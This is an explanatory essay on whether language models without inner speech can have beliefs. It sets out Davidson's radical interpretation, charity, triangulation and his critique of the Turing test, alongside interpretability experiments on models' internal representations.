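# Can AI systems without inner speech have beliefs? What interpretation-based accounts of belief imply

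## Belief, interpretation and inner speech: the background

Interpretation-based accounts of belief hold that a creature or machine has a belief when a suitable interpreter, trying to make sense of its words and actions, would be right to ascribe that belief to it. The American philosopher Donald Davidson worked out the most developed account of this kind from the 1970s onwards, with human speakers in mind. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are a new kind of case for these accounts. They converse fluently on almost any subject, apparently without inner speech.

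Suppose a user asks an AI model with access to a ticketing service to book a museum visit for Monday. The model replies that the museum is closed on Mondays, suggests Tuesday and, once the user agrees, buys two tickets for Tuesday morning. If a human assistant had done this, we would say that the assistant believed the museum was closed on Mondays. What would make it true that the model believes this?

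### Belief as an attitude to a proposition

Philosophers use "belief" for something ordinary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), a person believes something, roughly, whenever they take it to be the case, for example that there is a coffee mug on the desk. This doesn't require faith, doubt or reflection. The thing believed is a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. A propositional attitude is a state directed at a proposition, such as believing, wanting or intending. People can have different attitudes to the same proposition, as when a tourist fears that the museum is closed on Mondays, a cleaner hopes that it is, and an assistant believes that it is.

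The attitude matters as much as the proposition. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers (2025) notes that an AI system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one whose goal is a war. Belief also comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, and it is usually interpreted through bets. Someone with a credence of 0.75 that the restaurant is open should pay up to 75 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is open.

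At any given time, people are not thinking about most of what they believe. The assistant still believes that the museum is closed on Mondays while asleep or thinking about lunch. This is a standing belief. When the question comes up and the assistant thinks that the museum is closed on Mondays, that is a current judgment (philosophers say "occurrent"). People also have beliefs they have never considered. Someone who knows that there are eight planets presumably believes that there are fewer than eleven, and would agree at once if asked. So a belief need not be a sentence that the believer is saying inwardly at the time, and if inner speech matters to belief, it must matter in a less direct way.

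### Three accounts of what believing is

According to interpretivism, a system has a belief if and only if a suitable interpreter would correctly ascribe it. Donald Davidson's interpreter starts without knowing what a speaker means or believes, and works out both together from the speaker's behaviour. Daniel Dennett, the other leading interpretivist, looks for patterns in behaviour that can be described in terms of beliefs and desires but are hard to see in physical or engineering descriptions.

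Representationalists hold that to believe something, a system must have an internal state with that content and be able to use it to draw conclusions and make plans. Jerry Fodor took these states to be sentences in an innate "language of thought", while other representationalists think they are more like maps.

According to dispositionalism, to believe something is to be disposed to act, react and think in certain ways. Someone who believes that the museum is closed on Mondays tends to say so when asked, plan around it, and show surprise if they find it open. Later versions include private dispositions, including the disposition to say the thing silently to oneself, so inner speech can be part of belief but isn't required for it.

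According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary philosophers of mind accept the bulk of representationalism. An example from the same entry illustrates the case for interpretivism and dispositionalism. An alien called Rudolfo steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a party activist. Nobody knows what is going on in his head, if anything is. It still seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points. Interpretivists and dispositionalists accept this judgment as it stands, whereas a representationalist has to say that it rests on an assumption about what is going on in Rudolfo's head, which could turn out to be false.

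Interpretivism comes in stricter and looser forms. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) adopts the philosopher William Child's distinction between "pure" and "supplemented" interpretationism. On the pure view, a system has a belief if it can be interpreted as having it. The supplemented view also requires further background conditions, because one can interpret a thermometer as believing that it is 20 degrees, and hardly anyone wants to conclude that thermometers have beliefs. Dennett's condition is that ascribing the belief must explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact would.

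Thermostats and chess programs were long the standard examples of artificial believers. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) note in *Belief* that in much of the classic literature they counted as believers only on a strongly dispositionalist view, or only in a borrowed sense. Language models may have inner representations complex enough to count as believers under a wider range of theories. Seeing why requires knowing roughly how a model gets from a question to an answer.

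### How a language model produces text

The software first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The network then passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates each token's list by mixing in information from other tokens, weighted by relevance. Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) gives the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention lets the model connect "it" with "class". The numbers the network computes along the way are called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares them to neural activity in a brain. Activations change with every input, while the weights, the numbers that determine how one layer's output feeds the next, stay fixed once training is over.

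After the last layer the network multiplies the final list of numbers by a fixed matrix, which yields a score $z_t$ for every token $t$ in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(t \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_t/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the most likely tokens dominate. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. After "The museum is closed on", the model might give "Mondays" a probability of 0.9 and "Sundays" most of the rest. About one run in ten would then produce something other than "Mondays", so an interpreter who sees one answer has seen only one sample of the answers the model could produce.

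The weights come from training in stages. In pretraining, developers adjust them until the network predicts the next token well across a corpus that often runs to trillions of words. The resulting model continues text plausibly but follows instructions badly. Developers then train it to answer questions, using sample conversations and human rankings of rival answers. This training history does not show that the system only predicts tokens and so cannot believe anything. Millière and Buckner call that inference the "redescription fallacy". It mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does, and it overlooks the later training, which had other objectives. But rejecting the inference does not show that models have beliefs.

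As of 2026, many leading models are trained to write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that comes before the answer. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) describes the method as getting a model to generate extra text before its solution, and notes that the researchers who introduced it left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'". Each token of the chain becomes input for the next pass through the network, which lets a model solve problems with many dependent steps that a single pass cannot handle. Users may never see the chain. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) calls it an "inner monologue". The discussion of whether belief requires inner speech considers whether this term from human psychology is appropriate.

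The other addition is tools. Software around the model detects output in a set format, carries it out as a search, a calculation or a purchase, and feeds the result back in as text. Systems of this kind are called agents, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines them by their ability to act in the world with limited human oversight. The model in the museum example is an agent. Tools matter to an interpreter because a system that buys the Tuesday tickets provides a kind of evidence that talk alone does not.

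The distinction between standing belief and current judgment has a rough counterpart in a language model. Chalmers suggests that a network would encode active attitudes in its activations and inactive ones in its weights. But if the user mentions halfway through the conversation that the museum has changed its opening hours, the weights do not change, and the new information lasts only as long as the text that contains it. A human assistant may remember the new hours for years. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) observes that many of the beliefs one might ascribe to a model from a conversation are limited in this way to a single context window, the text the model can take in at once, or at best to one user's account.

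### What "without inner speech" can mean

Inner speech is the little voice in the head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) defines it as a mental phenomenon "both keyed to a natural language and often available to introspection". A natural language is one that people learn, such as Japanese or American Sign Language, so Fodor's innate language of thought does not qualify. The definition leaves open how inner speech relates to thinking. Inner speech may express thoughts that occur in some other medium, it may help thinking (as when someone repeats a phone number to remember it), or some episodes of it may themselves be thoughts.

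To say that a language model answers "without inner speech" may be to make any of these claims:

- No silent speech: no silent verbal episode occurs in the system before or while it answers.
- No draft: the system writes no text before the answer.
- No inner content: nothing inside the system carries the content of the answer.

The claims are independent enough that it is a mistake to infer one from another. People easily make this mistake, usually by inferring from the absence of a draft that there is no inner content. The psychologists Russell Hurlburt and Christopher Heavey have collected reports from people who say that they sometimes think a definite thought with no awareness of words or images. If the reports are accurate, human thought can have content without silent speech.

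Evidence that a model's internal state represents something has to go beyond a correlation between the two. Millière and Buckner set out two conditions on which theories of representation largely agree. The state must carry information about what it is said to represent, and the system must use that information to produce its behaviour. Researchers check for the information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to extract it from the model's activations. They check for use by altering the activations and seeing whether the output changes as it should if the state has the supposed content.

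Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports experiments of the second sort. For each word in the vocabulary, the researchers found the pattern of activations that makes Claude more likely to produce that word later. They then asked Claude to silently choose a sport and name it. Just before the answer, the "Soccer" pattern ranked first among these patterns, and Claude named soccer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with an equally strong one for "Rugby", Claude named rugby. Something inside Claude therefore carried the content of the answer and helped produce it, even though Claude had written no draft. The same technique works on intermediate steps. Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, but answers 6 if the researchers replace the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, although neither animal is named in the text.

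The soccer experiment is strong evidence against the claim that Claude has no inner content, but it leaves open whether Claude has silent speech. The full technical paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calls the patterns "unspoken words", and Claude can report them when asked, which looks a little like introspection. But the method searches only for patterns linked to words, so it could hardly have found anything else. It also produces a list of separate words, whereas speech has sentences. Chalmers gives an example of how much such a list can leave out. A system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

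Another of Anthropic's experiments pulls these two apart. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" pattern for "French". Asked to name the language, Claude said French, and asked for a famous author who wrote in it, gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. Asked only to continue the passage, it went on in fluent Spanish. Something inside was still keeping the text in Spanish, by a route that did not run through the silent word. (The technique is approximate, as the paper says, so it may have missed some other word-like pattern.)

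*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes experimental "latent reasoning" models, which are designed to do intermediate steps without converting them into words. The model takes its internal state $h_t$ at one step, transforms it into a new input $e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$, and repeats this a fixed number of times before it starts to write. In *CoLT* (2026), one such system, each step replaces a stretch of consecutive tokens from a written chain of thought, and training pushes the step's vector to encode the same information as those tokens. When the trained model is used, it produces no reasoning text, but the vectors are supposed to carry the content that text would have had.

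A draft guarantees little about what goes on inside. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the logical validity of a chain of thought can have little to do with whether the final answer is correct, and that models trained on nonsensical chains sometimes do better than models trained on sound ones. In such cases, reading the chain would not tell anyone how the model reached the answer. Rudolfo, if his head really is empty, meets the "no inner content" condition even if he fills a notepad before every reply.

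### What belief is and what shows that it is there

The question of what a belief is differs from the question of what would justify an observer in saying that a system has a particular belief. Similarly, a thermometer reading of 39 degrees is evidence of a fever but is not the fever itself. All parties agree that acting as though a museum is closed on Mondays is good evidence of believing that it is. They disagree about whether the belief is simply a reliable disposition to act that way, or whether that disposition is only a sign of something further.

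Arguments about machine belief often go wrong by overlooking the disagreement between interpretivists and representationalists about what belief is. Someone who says that a model's answers might be mere output, with no belief behind them, assumes that belief is something behind the output, which interpretivists deny. Someone who replies that the model passes every behavioural test anyone can devise gives representationalists good evidence of belief, but not proof. Chalmers's term "quasi-belief" lets the two sides continue the discussion despite this disagreement. A system has a quasi-belief when its behaviour can be interpreted as believing, whether or not it really believes. The Simons Foundation's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the abstract of a talk by Chalmers, applies the term to the models that people converse with. On a pure interpretationism, quasi-belief is the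 same as belief. Representationalists think a system could have a quasi-belief without really believing, and that only facts about its internal workings can settle whether it does.

The importance of the soccer experiment therefore depends on the theory of belief. Representationalists will see it as bearing directly on whether the model has the kind of state that belief requires. Davidson's interpreter may use only behaviour and so must ignore it. But an interpretation-based account need not exclude such evidence. In a 1974 reply to Davidson, the philosopher David Lewis asked the interpreter to start with all the physical facts about a person and work out the person's beliefs, desires and meanings from them. An interpreter who approached a model in this way could use its activations as evidence.

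## How Davidson's interpreter works out what a speaker believes

Davidson's interpreter starts with much less than Lewis's. The interpreter has only what the speaker says and does and what is happening nearby, with no dictionary or bilingual guide. Davidson called working out the speaker's meanings and beliefs from this evidence "radical interpretation", a task he adapted from the "radical translation" of his teacher, W. V. Quine. As Ludwig (2011) explains in *Donald Davidson*, the main difference is that Quine's translator matches sentences to patterns of stimulation at the speaker's senses, while Davidson's interpreter matches them to events that both people can observe.

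Nobody learns a language this way, and Davidson never thought anyone did. "Could There Be a Science of Rationality?" (1995), reprinted in his posthumous collection *Problems of Rationality* (2004), separates an official story from an unofficial one. In the unofficial story, people meet each other with countless assumptions about what others want and mean, and revise an assumption when it fails. In the official story, an interpreter can use only evidence that could be had before knowing the content of any of the speaker's attitudes. Jerry Fodor and the linguist Noam Chomsky objected that neither linguists nor children work like this. Davidson answered that he was asking a different question: what it is about thought and speech that makes them intelligible to other people.

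### Sentences held true

The interpreter needs evidence she can gather without already knowing what the speaker believes or means. Davidson chose the attitude of holding a sentence true. An interpreter can often tell that a speaker holds a sentence true without knowing what it means, because the speaker asserts it sincerely or nods when someone else does. Suppose, to use Quine's example, that a speaker holds "Gavagai" true only when a rabbit runs past, and does so every time. The interpreter can conclude that "Gavagai" means that there is a rabbit only if the speaker believes, on those occasions, that there is a rabbit. If the speaker takes every rabbit for a squirrel, "Gavagai" may well mean that there is a squirrel.

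Ellis, in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, adopts Davidson's description of holding true as a "vector" of meaning and belief. The speaker accepts the sentence because it means that p and the speaker believes that p. An interpreter who knew either the meaning or the belief could work out the other, but at the start the interpreter knows neither.

Before interpreting a speaker's words, the interpreter can tell only very roughly what the speaker believes from what the speaker does. Someone who stays away from the museum on a Monday may believe that it is closed on Mondays, that it is closed this week, or that the queue will be too long. In "A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action" (1980), Davidson points out that we generally find out exactly what people believe or want by interpreting their speech. So the interpreter has to work out belief and meaning together.

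### How charity breaks the circle

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had already faced a similar problem in the theory of choice. When people choose between bets, their choice depends on how much they want each prize and how likely they think they are to win it, but an observer sees only the choice. Ramsey held likelihood fixed by showing how to find, from choices alone, a proposition that the person considers exactly as likely as not. Bets on that proposition reveal how much the person values various prizes, and the observer can then use those values to infer the person's other credences from other bets.

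Davidson's interpreter holds belief constant by assuming that the speaker is largely consistent and largely right. This assumption is the principle of charity, which Davidson sometimes preferred to call "rational accommodation". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Donald Davidson* divides the principle into two parts. Coherence is the assumption that the speaker's beliefs fit together rationally. Correspondence is the assumption that the speaker's beliefs, above all the perceptual ones, are about the things that cause them. Given both assumptions, an interpreter who sees a speaker accept "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past can conclude that the speaker believes there is a rabbit, and can tentatively interpret the sentence as meaning that there is a rabbit.

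Any particular reading may turn out to be wrong. The interpreter uses a first batch of readings to predict what the speaker will accept next. When some predictions fail, the interpreter changes either a meaning or a belief, whichever makes better sense of the whole. On Davidson's view, the interpreter cannot give up charity itself, because without it there would be no standard to guide the revisions.

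Under the principle of charity, some kinds of agreement between interpreter and speaker count more than others, so the interpreter does not simply maximize the number of true beliefs. In the 1980 essay, Davidson says that agreement about general regularities usually matters more than about single cases, and that agreement about what is in plain view matters more than about what is hidden, inferred or badly seen. The interpreter should also preserve the speaker's sense of what is evidence for what, especially where it helps give the speaker's words their meaning. Davidson admits that he cannot make these rules very exact, and he doubts that anyone can make them fully exact.

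### From sentences to a theory of truth

The interpreter needs a finite set of rules that covers every sentence the speaker could use. A list of sentences with their meanings would not be enough, because any speaker can produce and understand sentences that nobody has used before. Davidson took the form of these rules from the Polish logician Alfred Tarski, who had shown how to define truth for formal languages. The resulting theory has theorems of the form "S is true if and only if p", where S names one of the speaker's sentences and p is a sentence in the interpreter's own language.

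Ludwig illustrates this with a scrap of French. Three of the rules, slightly simplified, are enough to show how it works:

- "Jean" refers to John, and "Marie" refers to Mary.
- A sentence made of a name, "aime" and another name is true if and only if the person the opening name refers to loves the person the closing name refers to.
- A sentence that begins "Ce n'est pas le cas que" is true if and only if the rest of it is not true.

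The French sentence "Ce n'est pas le cas que Jean aime Marie" is true, by the rule for negation, if and only if "Jean aime Marie" is not true. "Jean aime Marie" is true, by the rule for "aime", if and only if the person "Jean" refers to loves the person "Marie" refers to. Since "Jean" refers to John and "Marie" refers to Mary, the resulting theorem is that the original sentence is true if and only if John does not love Mary. The proof shows what each word contributes. For sentences with words like "I", "that" and "now", the theorems must also refer to the speaker and the time.

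Getting meaning out of truth in this way raises an obvious worry. "Snow is white" is true if and only if grass is green, since both are true, but "grass is green" is not a translation of "Snow is white". Davidson's first answer relied on holism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that such a mistake spreads to other sentences, so a theory that links the German "Schnee" with grass will go wrong as soon as a German points at a snowdrift and says "Das ist Schnee".

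This answer isn't quite enough. As Ludwig reports, critics in the 1970s noticed that adding "and the earth moves" to the rule for any predicate keeps every theorem true but makes the translations absurd. An interpreter could reply that nobody treats doubts about astronomy as a reason to doubt that Marie is asleep, but the critics can switch to "and 2 + 2 = 4", which nobody doubts. The interpreter needs some reason to prefer the theory without such additions, and it is not clear that the speaker's behaviour alone can provide one.

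### A worked case: cows and bulls

In "What Thought Requires" (2001), Davidson describes a learner who says "That's a cow" of a bull. She may have mistaken the bull for a cow, or she may be correctly using "cow" for a wider class that includes bulls. To tell which, Davidson suggests finding out when she will also accept "That's an udder".

In a simple case of radical interpretation, a farmer describes whatever animal is at hand with two one-word sentences, "Bova" and "Udra". From many clear cases, the interpreter has concluded that "Udra" is true if and only if the animal has an udder. Two readings of "Bova" remain possible: that the animal is a cow, or that it is a cow or a bull.

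| What happens | The farmer's response | If "Bova" means cow | If "Bova" means cow or bull |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cow stands in plain view | Accepts "Bova" | True belief | True belief |
| A bull stands behind a hedge at dusk | Accepts "Bova" | False belief | True belief |
| The bull is still behind the hedge | Accepts "Udra" | False belief | False belief |
| The bull walks out into good light | Rejects "Bova" | True belief | False belief |

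After the response to the bull behind the hedge, the wider reading, "cow or bull", does better because it makes the farmer right both times. After all four responses, each reading gives the farmer two false beliefs, so the interpreter has to weigh the errors, as Davidson proposes, rather than count them. If "Bova" means cow, both errors occur at dusk with a hedge in the way, and one explains the other, since a farmer who takes the animal for a cow will expect an udder. If "Bova" means cow or bull, the farmer looks at a bull in good light and denies that it is either. The interpreter should therefore choose "cow" and adopt the theorem that "Bova", said by a speaker at a time, is true if and only if the animal the speaker is then indicating is a cow. Part of the evidence for what "Bova" means comes from "Udra".

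On a third possible reading, "Bova" means that the animal looks like a cow from here, and "Udra" that it looks as if it has an udder. The farmer has then made no mistakes. If charity were a matter of minimising error, the interpreter would choose this kind of reading here and nearly everywhere else, and no speaker would ever talk about anything but appearances. The farmer's attitude to his earlier remark could rule this reading out. Once the bull has come out, he might take back what he said at the hedge. If he had been talking only about how the animal looked, he would have nothing to take back, because it did look like a cow.

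### Error and the shared world

Davidson thinks a great deal depends on this last step. A person has mastered the difference between believing truly and believing falsely on learning to think things like "I thought it was an oasis". He contrasts this with an octopus trained to tell a V from a W. When the octopus picks the wrong letter we may call it a mistake, but the standard is ours. Whatever the octopus does fits some rule or other, and nothing shows that the octopus was trying to follow the one we had in mind. To have a concept, Davidson argues, a creature must be able to entertain the thought that it has got something wrong. (Whether it must also have the concept of a belief is a further question.)

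The same essay explains how a belief comes to be about cows or lions. The philosopher Tyler Burge had proposed that a perceptual belief is about whatever normally causes it. Davidson objects that such a belief has too many normal causes. When someone sees a lion, light enters the eye and nerves fire, and these cause the belief just as regularly as the lion does. On Burge's proposal, it is therefore unclear why the belief is about the lion rather than the light or the nerve firings.

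Davidson's answer is triangulation. Two people see a lion, and each sees the other hide. Different light reaches each of them and they share no nerve firings, so the lion is the nearest common cause of their reactions. If one of them, in poor light, reacts to the lion as if it were a gazelle, the other's reaction also provides a standard for judging this a mistake, which the first person's own responses could not provide. Davidson calls these conditions necessary but not sufficient for having concepts, since the two people also need a network of related concepts. An objector could fairly say that the example shows how the idea of error might arise without ruling out other ways.

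### Starting from preferences

Davidson's interpreter needs more than the all-or-nothing attitude of holding a sentence true. To interpret words such as "electron" or "inflation", which do not attach directly to anything in view, the interpreter needs to know what the speaker counts as evidence for what, and how strongly, and this requires credences. Holding true also has no direct connection with what people do. In the 1980 essay Davidson therefore starts from the speaker's preference for one sentence being true rather than another. The interpreter can in principle detect this preference without knowing what either sentence means. The preference depends on the three things the interpreter is trying to find out: what the sentences mean to the speaker, how much the speaker wants what they describe, and how likely the speaker thinks it is.

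The mathematics comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Write $\mathrm{des}(S)$ for how desirable the speaker finds the truth of S, and $P(S)$ for the speaker's credence in S. A tautology such as "S or not-S" is bound to be true, by way of S or by way of not-S, so its desirability is an average of the two, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\mathrm{des}(S \text{ or not-}S) = P(S)\,\mathrm{des}(S) + P(\text{not-}S)\,\mathrm{des}(\text{not-}S)$$

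Nobody has any reason to care whether a tautology is true, so Jeffrey sets its desirability at 0. Since $P(\text{not-}S) = 1 - P(S)$, the equation then gives

$$P(S) = \frac{\mathrm{des}(\text{not-}S)}{\mathrm{des}(\text{not-}S) - \mathrm{des}(S)}$$

Suppose $\mathrm{des}(S) = 3$ and $\mathrm{des}(\text{not-}S) = -1$. Then $P(S) = -1/(-1 - 3) = 0.25$. This makes intuitive sense, because someone who would be delighted to learn that S is true, and only slightly sorry to learn that it is false, was not expecting it to be true.

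The interpreter can learn a good deal from the speaker's ranking without assuming the numbers 3 and −1. Suppose the speaker likes S and T equally, prefers both to a tautology, and would mind T being false more than S being false. Then the speaker must think T is more likely than S. (If $\mathrm{des}(\text{not-}T)$ is −3, for example, $P(T)$ is 0.5.) Jeffrey showed that enough comparisons of this sort yield scales for both credence and desirability, given some assumptions about how rich the ranking is.

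This assumes that the interpreter can recognise "not" in the speaker's language, which Davidson also works out from preferences. A sentence and its negation cannot both be more desirable than a tautology, or both less desirable, because the tautology's desirability is an average of theirs. So the interpreter looks for an expression that fits this pattern whatever sentences it is attached to. Davidson uses "not both", a connective from which logicians can build all the others. For example, "not both S and S" means "not S". The interpreter cannot yet recognise a tautology to use as the zero point, so Davidson constructs one from the unknown connective. He then argues that if a truth-functional connective fits the pattern for every sentence, and the speaker is not indifferent about everything, it must be "not both".

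After that, the interpreter can calculate the speaker's credence in each of the speaker's sentences without having interpreted any whole sentence. The last step is to work out what the sentences mean. If the speaker's credence in a sentence rises when the coffee is ready and falls when it is not, the interpreter tries the theorem that the sentence is true if and only if the coffee is ready. For more theoretical sentences, the interpreter looks at how changes in one credence go with changes in others.

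The formal theory fits only perfect logicians whose credences always follow the evidence. Davidson concedes this in the 1995 essay, where he writes that the theory has no place for inconsistency and that anyone applying it to actual people will need "large doses" of charity. He also concedes that it is static and does not cover how a speaker should take in new information. The theory shows that an interpreter can work out a speaker's beliefs, desires and meanings together from preferences alone, provided that the speaker is rational enough.

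### Holism and indeterminacy

At every stage the interpreter has fixed one thing by its relations to others, and Davidson thinks this reflects what beliefs are. Nobody could believe that the museum is closed on Mondays without other beliefs about museums, closing or days of the week. His own example in the 2001 essay is the concept of a man. We would not say that someone had this concept if they had no idea that fathers are men or that adults have thoughts. A horse can tell men from other animals, but that ability alone does not give it our concept. Davidson compares interpretation with measurement, since it makes no more sense to assign a meaning to one isolated sentence than to assign a weight to one isolated object.

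The philosopher Michael Dummett objected that holism makes language impossible to learn, since children learn it bit by bit. Davidson's holism is milder than this objection suggests. He insists that people who differ in many beliefs can still share a concept, and that perception ties some concepts to the world more directly than others. But he never says how many related beliefs a person needs in order to have a concept.

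Because of holism, an interpreter can often assign different meanings to a speaker's words and compensate by assigning the speaker different beliefs, so more than one theory fits all the evidence. Davidson calls this no more troublesome than being able to weigh things in grams or in ounces. The numbers differ, but they record the same pattern.

Ludwig thinks the comparison with grams and ounces hides a serious difficulty. Wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts, so an interpreter could pair "Gavagai" with either. To the interpreter, these are different interpretations because they ascribe beliefs about different things, whereas "a kilogram" and "a thousand grams" ascribe the same weight. *Meaning, Truth and Interpretation* draws the natural conclusion that the radical interpreter's evidence is too limited to settle what the speaker means. Davidson's defence is that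 the facts about meaning go no further than the evidence available to an interpreter, so neither theory misses any fact. This is consistent, but it will persuade only someone who already accepts that meaning and belief are available to interpreters in this way. The comparison seems fair for small trade-offs, such as whether a speaker is wrong about what counts as a village or just uses "village" a little differently, but it is much less convincing for rabbits and rabbit parts.

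### Why a believer has to be rational

Davidson holds that a creature with no rationality would have no beliefs at all. His argument relies on holism, the view that a state counts as a particular belief because of its relations to other states. The belief that the branch on the path is dangerous, for example, follows from some beliefs, conflicts with others and, given a desire to protect walkers, supports moving the branch. Without enough of these rational relations, nothing would make the state a belief about that branch rather than something else. In the 1980 essay, Davidson says that an interpreter who accepts great or obvious departures from rationality threatens the intelligibility of the beliefs they are ascribing.

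People are still irrational at times, and Davidson wrote several essays on how this is possible. In "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982), a man throws a branch off a park path into a hedge. On the tram home he thinks the branch may stick out and hurt someone, so he goes back and returns it to the path. Each action makes sense given what he believes at the time. But if he also judges that, all things considered, the trip back is not worth the trouble, then going back is irrational by his own standards. We can describe this lapse only because we already know what he believes about branches, hedges and walkers, and those beliefs are reasonable. Davidson calls irrationality "a failure within the house of reason". On this view, neither a stone nor a machine that produces sentences at random is irrational.

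Ellis raises a deeper doubt about whether what an interpreter must assume reveals anything about what beliefs are. A representationalist, who thinks of beliefs as inner states, will say that a mind might be uninterpretable, and Ellis finds little in Davidson's writings that rules this out without already assuming that interpretation is relevant. The objection seems right about the claim that every believer must be interpretable, but it is weaker against the claim that believers must be fairly rational, because the argument from content does not need an interpreter. A representationalist can agree that an inner state with no rational connection to any other would not be a belief about the branch.

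### McGinn's objection

The other half of charity, that speakers must be largely right about the world, is more controversial. McGinn argues against it by reductio in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*. If interpretation had to be charitable in Davidson's sense, traditional sceptical worries about the external world and other minds would not arise, which is absurd. People have wondered for centuries whether life might be a dream, and they do not seem to have been talking nonsense. McGinn proposes that the interpreter instead ascribe perceptual experiences to the speaker before ascribing any beliefs or meanings.

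The best reply to McGinn is to accept the consequence and deny that it is absurd. Davidson did think that wholesale scepticism fails to make sense, so the implication is not unwelcome to him. He does need to explain why scepticism seems to make sense, and he has a plausible explanation. Any particular belief about the world may be false, and it is easy to infer, mistakenly, that all of them may be false together. The farmer can be wrong about the animal behind the hedge, but if the farmer's use of "Bova" had never had anything to do with cows, there would be no reason to say that he was wrong about cows.

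Triangulation also offers a reply to McGinn's alternative. To ascribe an experience of a rabbit rather than of a pattern of light, the interpreter must already have identified the rabbit as what the speaker is responding to. This applies the correspondence half of charity one step earlier. McGinn could answer that an experience of a rabbit does not guarantee a true belief. A speaker convinced that all rabbits are holograms might see them clearly and still be wrong about them every time. So triangulation answers the reductio better than it answers the alternative method, and "largely true beliefs" is the condition of Davidson's that a critic can most reasonably reject. This matters for machines because an interpreter who followed McGinn's order with a language model would have to decide whether it has perceptual experiences before ascribing any beliefs to it.

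### Four tests for a candidate believer

Davidson's essays give an interpreter four things to check in any candidate for belief, whether a farmer, an octopus or a chatbot. He treats them as parts of one condition, so a candidate must pass all four.

- Do its words and actions form a coherent pattern? One assignment of beliefs, desires and meanings has to make sense of most of what it says and does. Isolated lapses are compatible with this if the rest of the pattern helps to explain them. Contradictions on obvious matters, with nothing to explain them, count heavily against it.
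- Are its beliefs largely true? The interpreter should look mainly at plain and observable matters, and should expect errors to cluster where the candidate was badly placed to know.
- Can the interpreter trace its words to a world that both of them share? There must be objects and events that cause its responses and that the interpreter can also observe. Davidson's case that conversation alone cannot show that a machine thinks depends on this test.
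- Does it grasp that it can be wrong? Giving a different answer the next time is not enough, since the trained octopus can do that much. The candidate has to treat its earlier answer as a mistake about how things were, as the farmer did when he took back what he had said at the hedge.

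## Davidson's case that conversation alone cannot show that a machine thinks

Davidson published two essays about computers in 1990, "Turing's Test" and "Representation and Interpretation". In both he allows that a machine could think, but denies that anyone could find out whether it does just by exchanging typed messages with it, however good its answers were. An interpreter who sees only the messages cannot trace the machine's words to a world the two share.

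### Turing's test, modified twice

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator types questions to a woman and a computer, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that by 2000 a computer would have at least a 30 per cent chance of fooling an average interrogator for five minutes, and Davidson thought the prediction was probably right. Davidson sympathised with hiding the contestants, because he would still believe that his best friend could think if the friend turned out to have hatched from an egg or to be made of silicon.

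Davidson thought the comparison with a woman was a distraction, because it rewards tricks and because something might think even if nobody could mistake it for a person. In his modified version, the interrogator questions a single object and must decide whether it thinks.

Suppose the object answers in good English, and its answers fit the questions and one another and show knowledge of the world. This can hardly be an accident, so Davidson accepts that thought is responsible for the answers, but it may not be the object's thought. A hidden person might be typing them. Even if the interrogator learns that nobody is, the programmer may have known what the words stood for and given the object only rules for connecting words with other words. In that case the interrogator is right to read the answers as English, but their meaning comes from the programmer, and the object means nothing by them.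 Similarly, when a museum's answering machine plays the message "We are closed on Mondays", the sentence is meaningful and true, and whoever recorded it believed it, but nobody thinks that the machine does.

In ordinary life we can usually tell that someone thinks without knowing what they think, because we can see that they are a person. In the test, the interrogator sees only words on a screen, and so can establish that the object thinks only by establishing what it means. That requires knowing what things and events it is responding to with its words, which the screen does not show.

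Davidson agrees with Turing that the evidence for thought must be open to observers, so he doesn't fault the test for ignoring what goes on inside the machine. He objects that it lets the interrogator observe too little from the outside. So he modifies the test again to let the interrogator watch the object deal with things they can both perceive. Davidson notes that the object doesn't need human eyes, since blind people can perceive the same things as sighted people. But it must respond to many of the features of the world that the interrogator can notice, and the interrogator must be able to find out that it does.

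This three-way interaction is Davidson's triangulation, which also helps to settle what the object's words are about, as it does for the two people who hide from the lion. Without it, the words could be about too many different things. *Triangulating on Thought and Norms* gives the example of a reaction to a news report, whose causes run from the television set back to the Big Bang. The causes of a text-only model's use of "dog" include numbered tokens, web pages, writers and dogs. When people talk to such a model, the text is the only nearby thing that both can respond to.

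### Cogs and Swampman

Suppose the object now has a camera and says "That's a dog" whenever a dog is in view. Davidson is still not satisfied, because a programmer could have installed the camera and a routine that produces the sentence. He asks us to imagine a person who learned the word "dog" from cogs, creatures that look exactly like dogs but aren't. When she meets a real dog and says "That's a dog", she is mistaken, because her word applies to cogs. Her present dispositions match ours, and only her past gives her word a different meaning. Davidson, who credits the argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, concludes that a computer that has never experienced a dog cannot mean dog by "dog". He adds that there is no reason to think it means anything at all.

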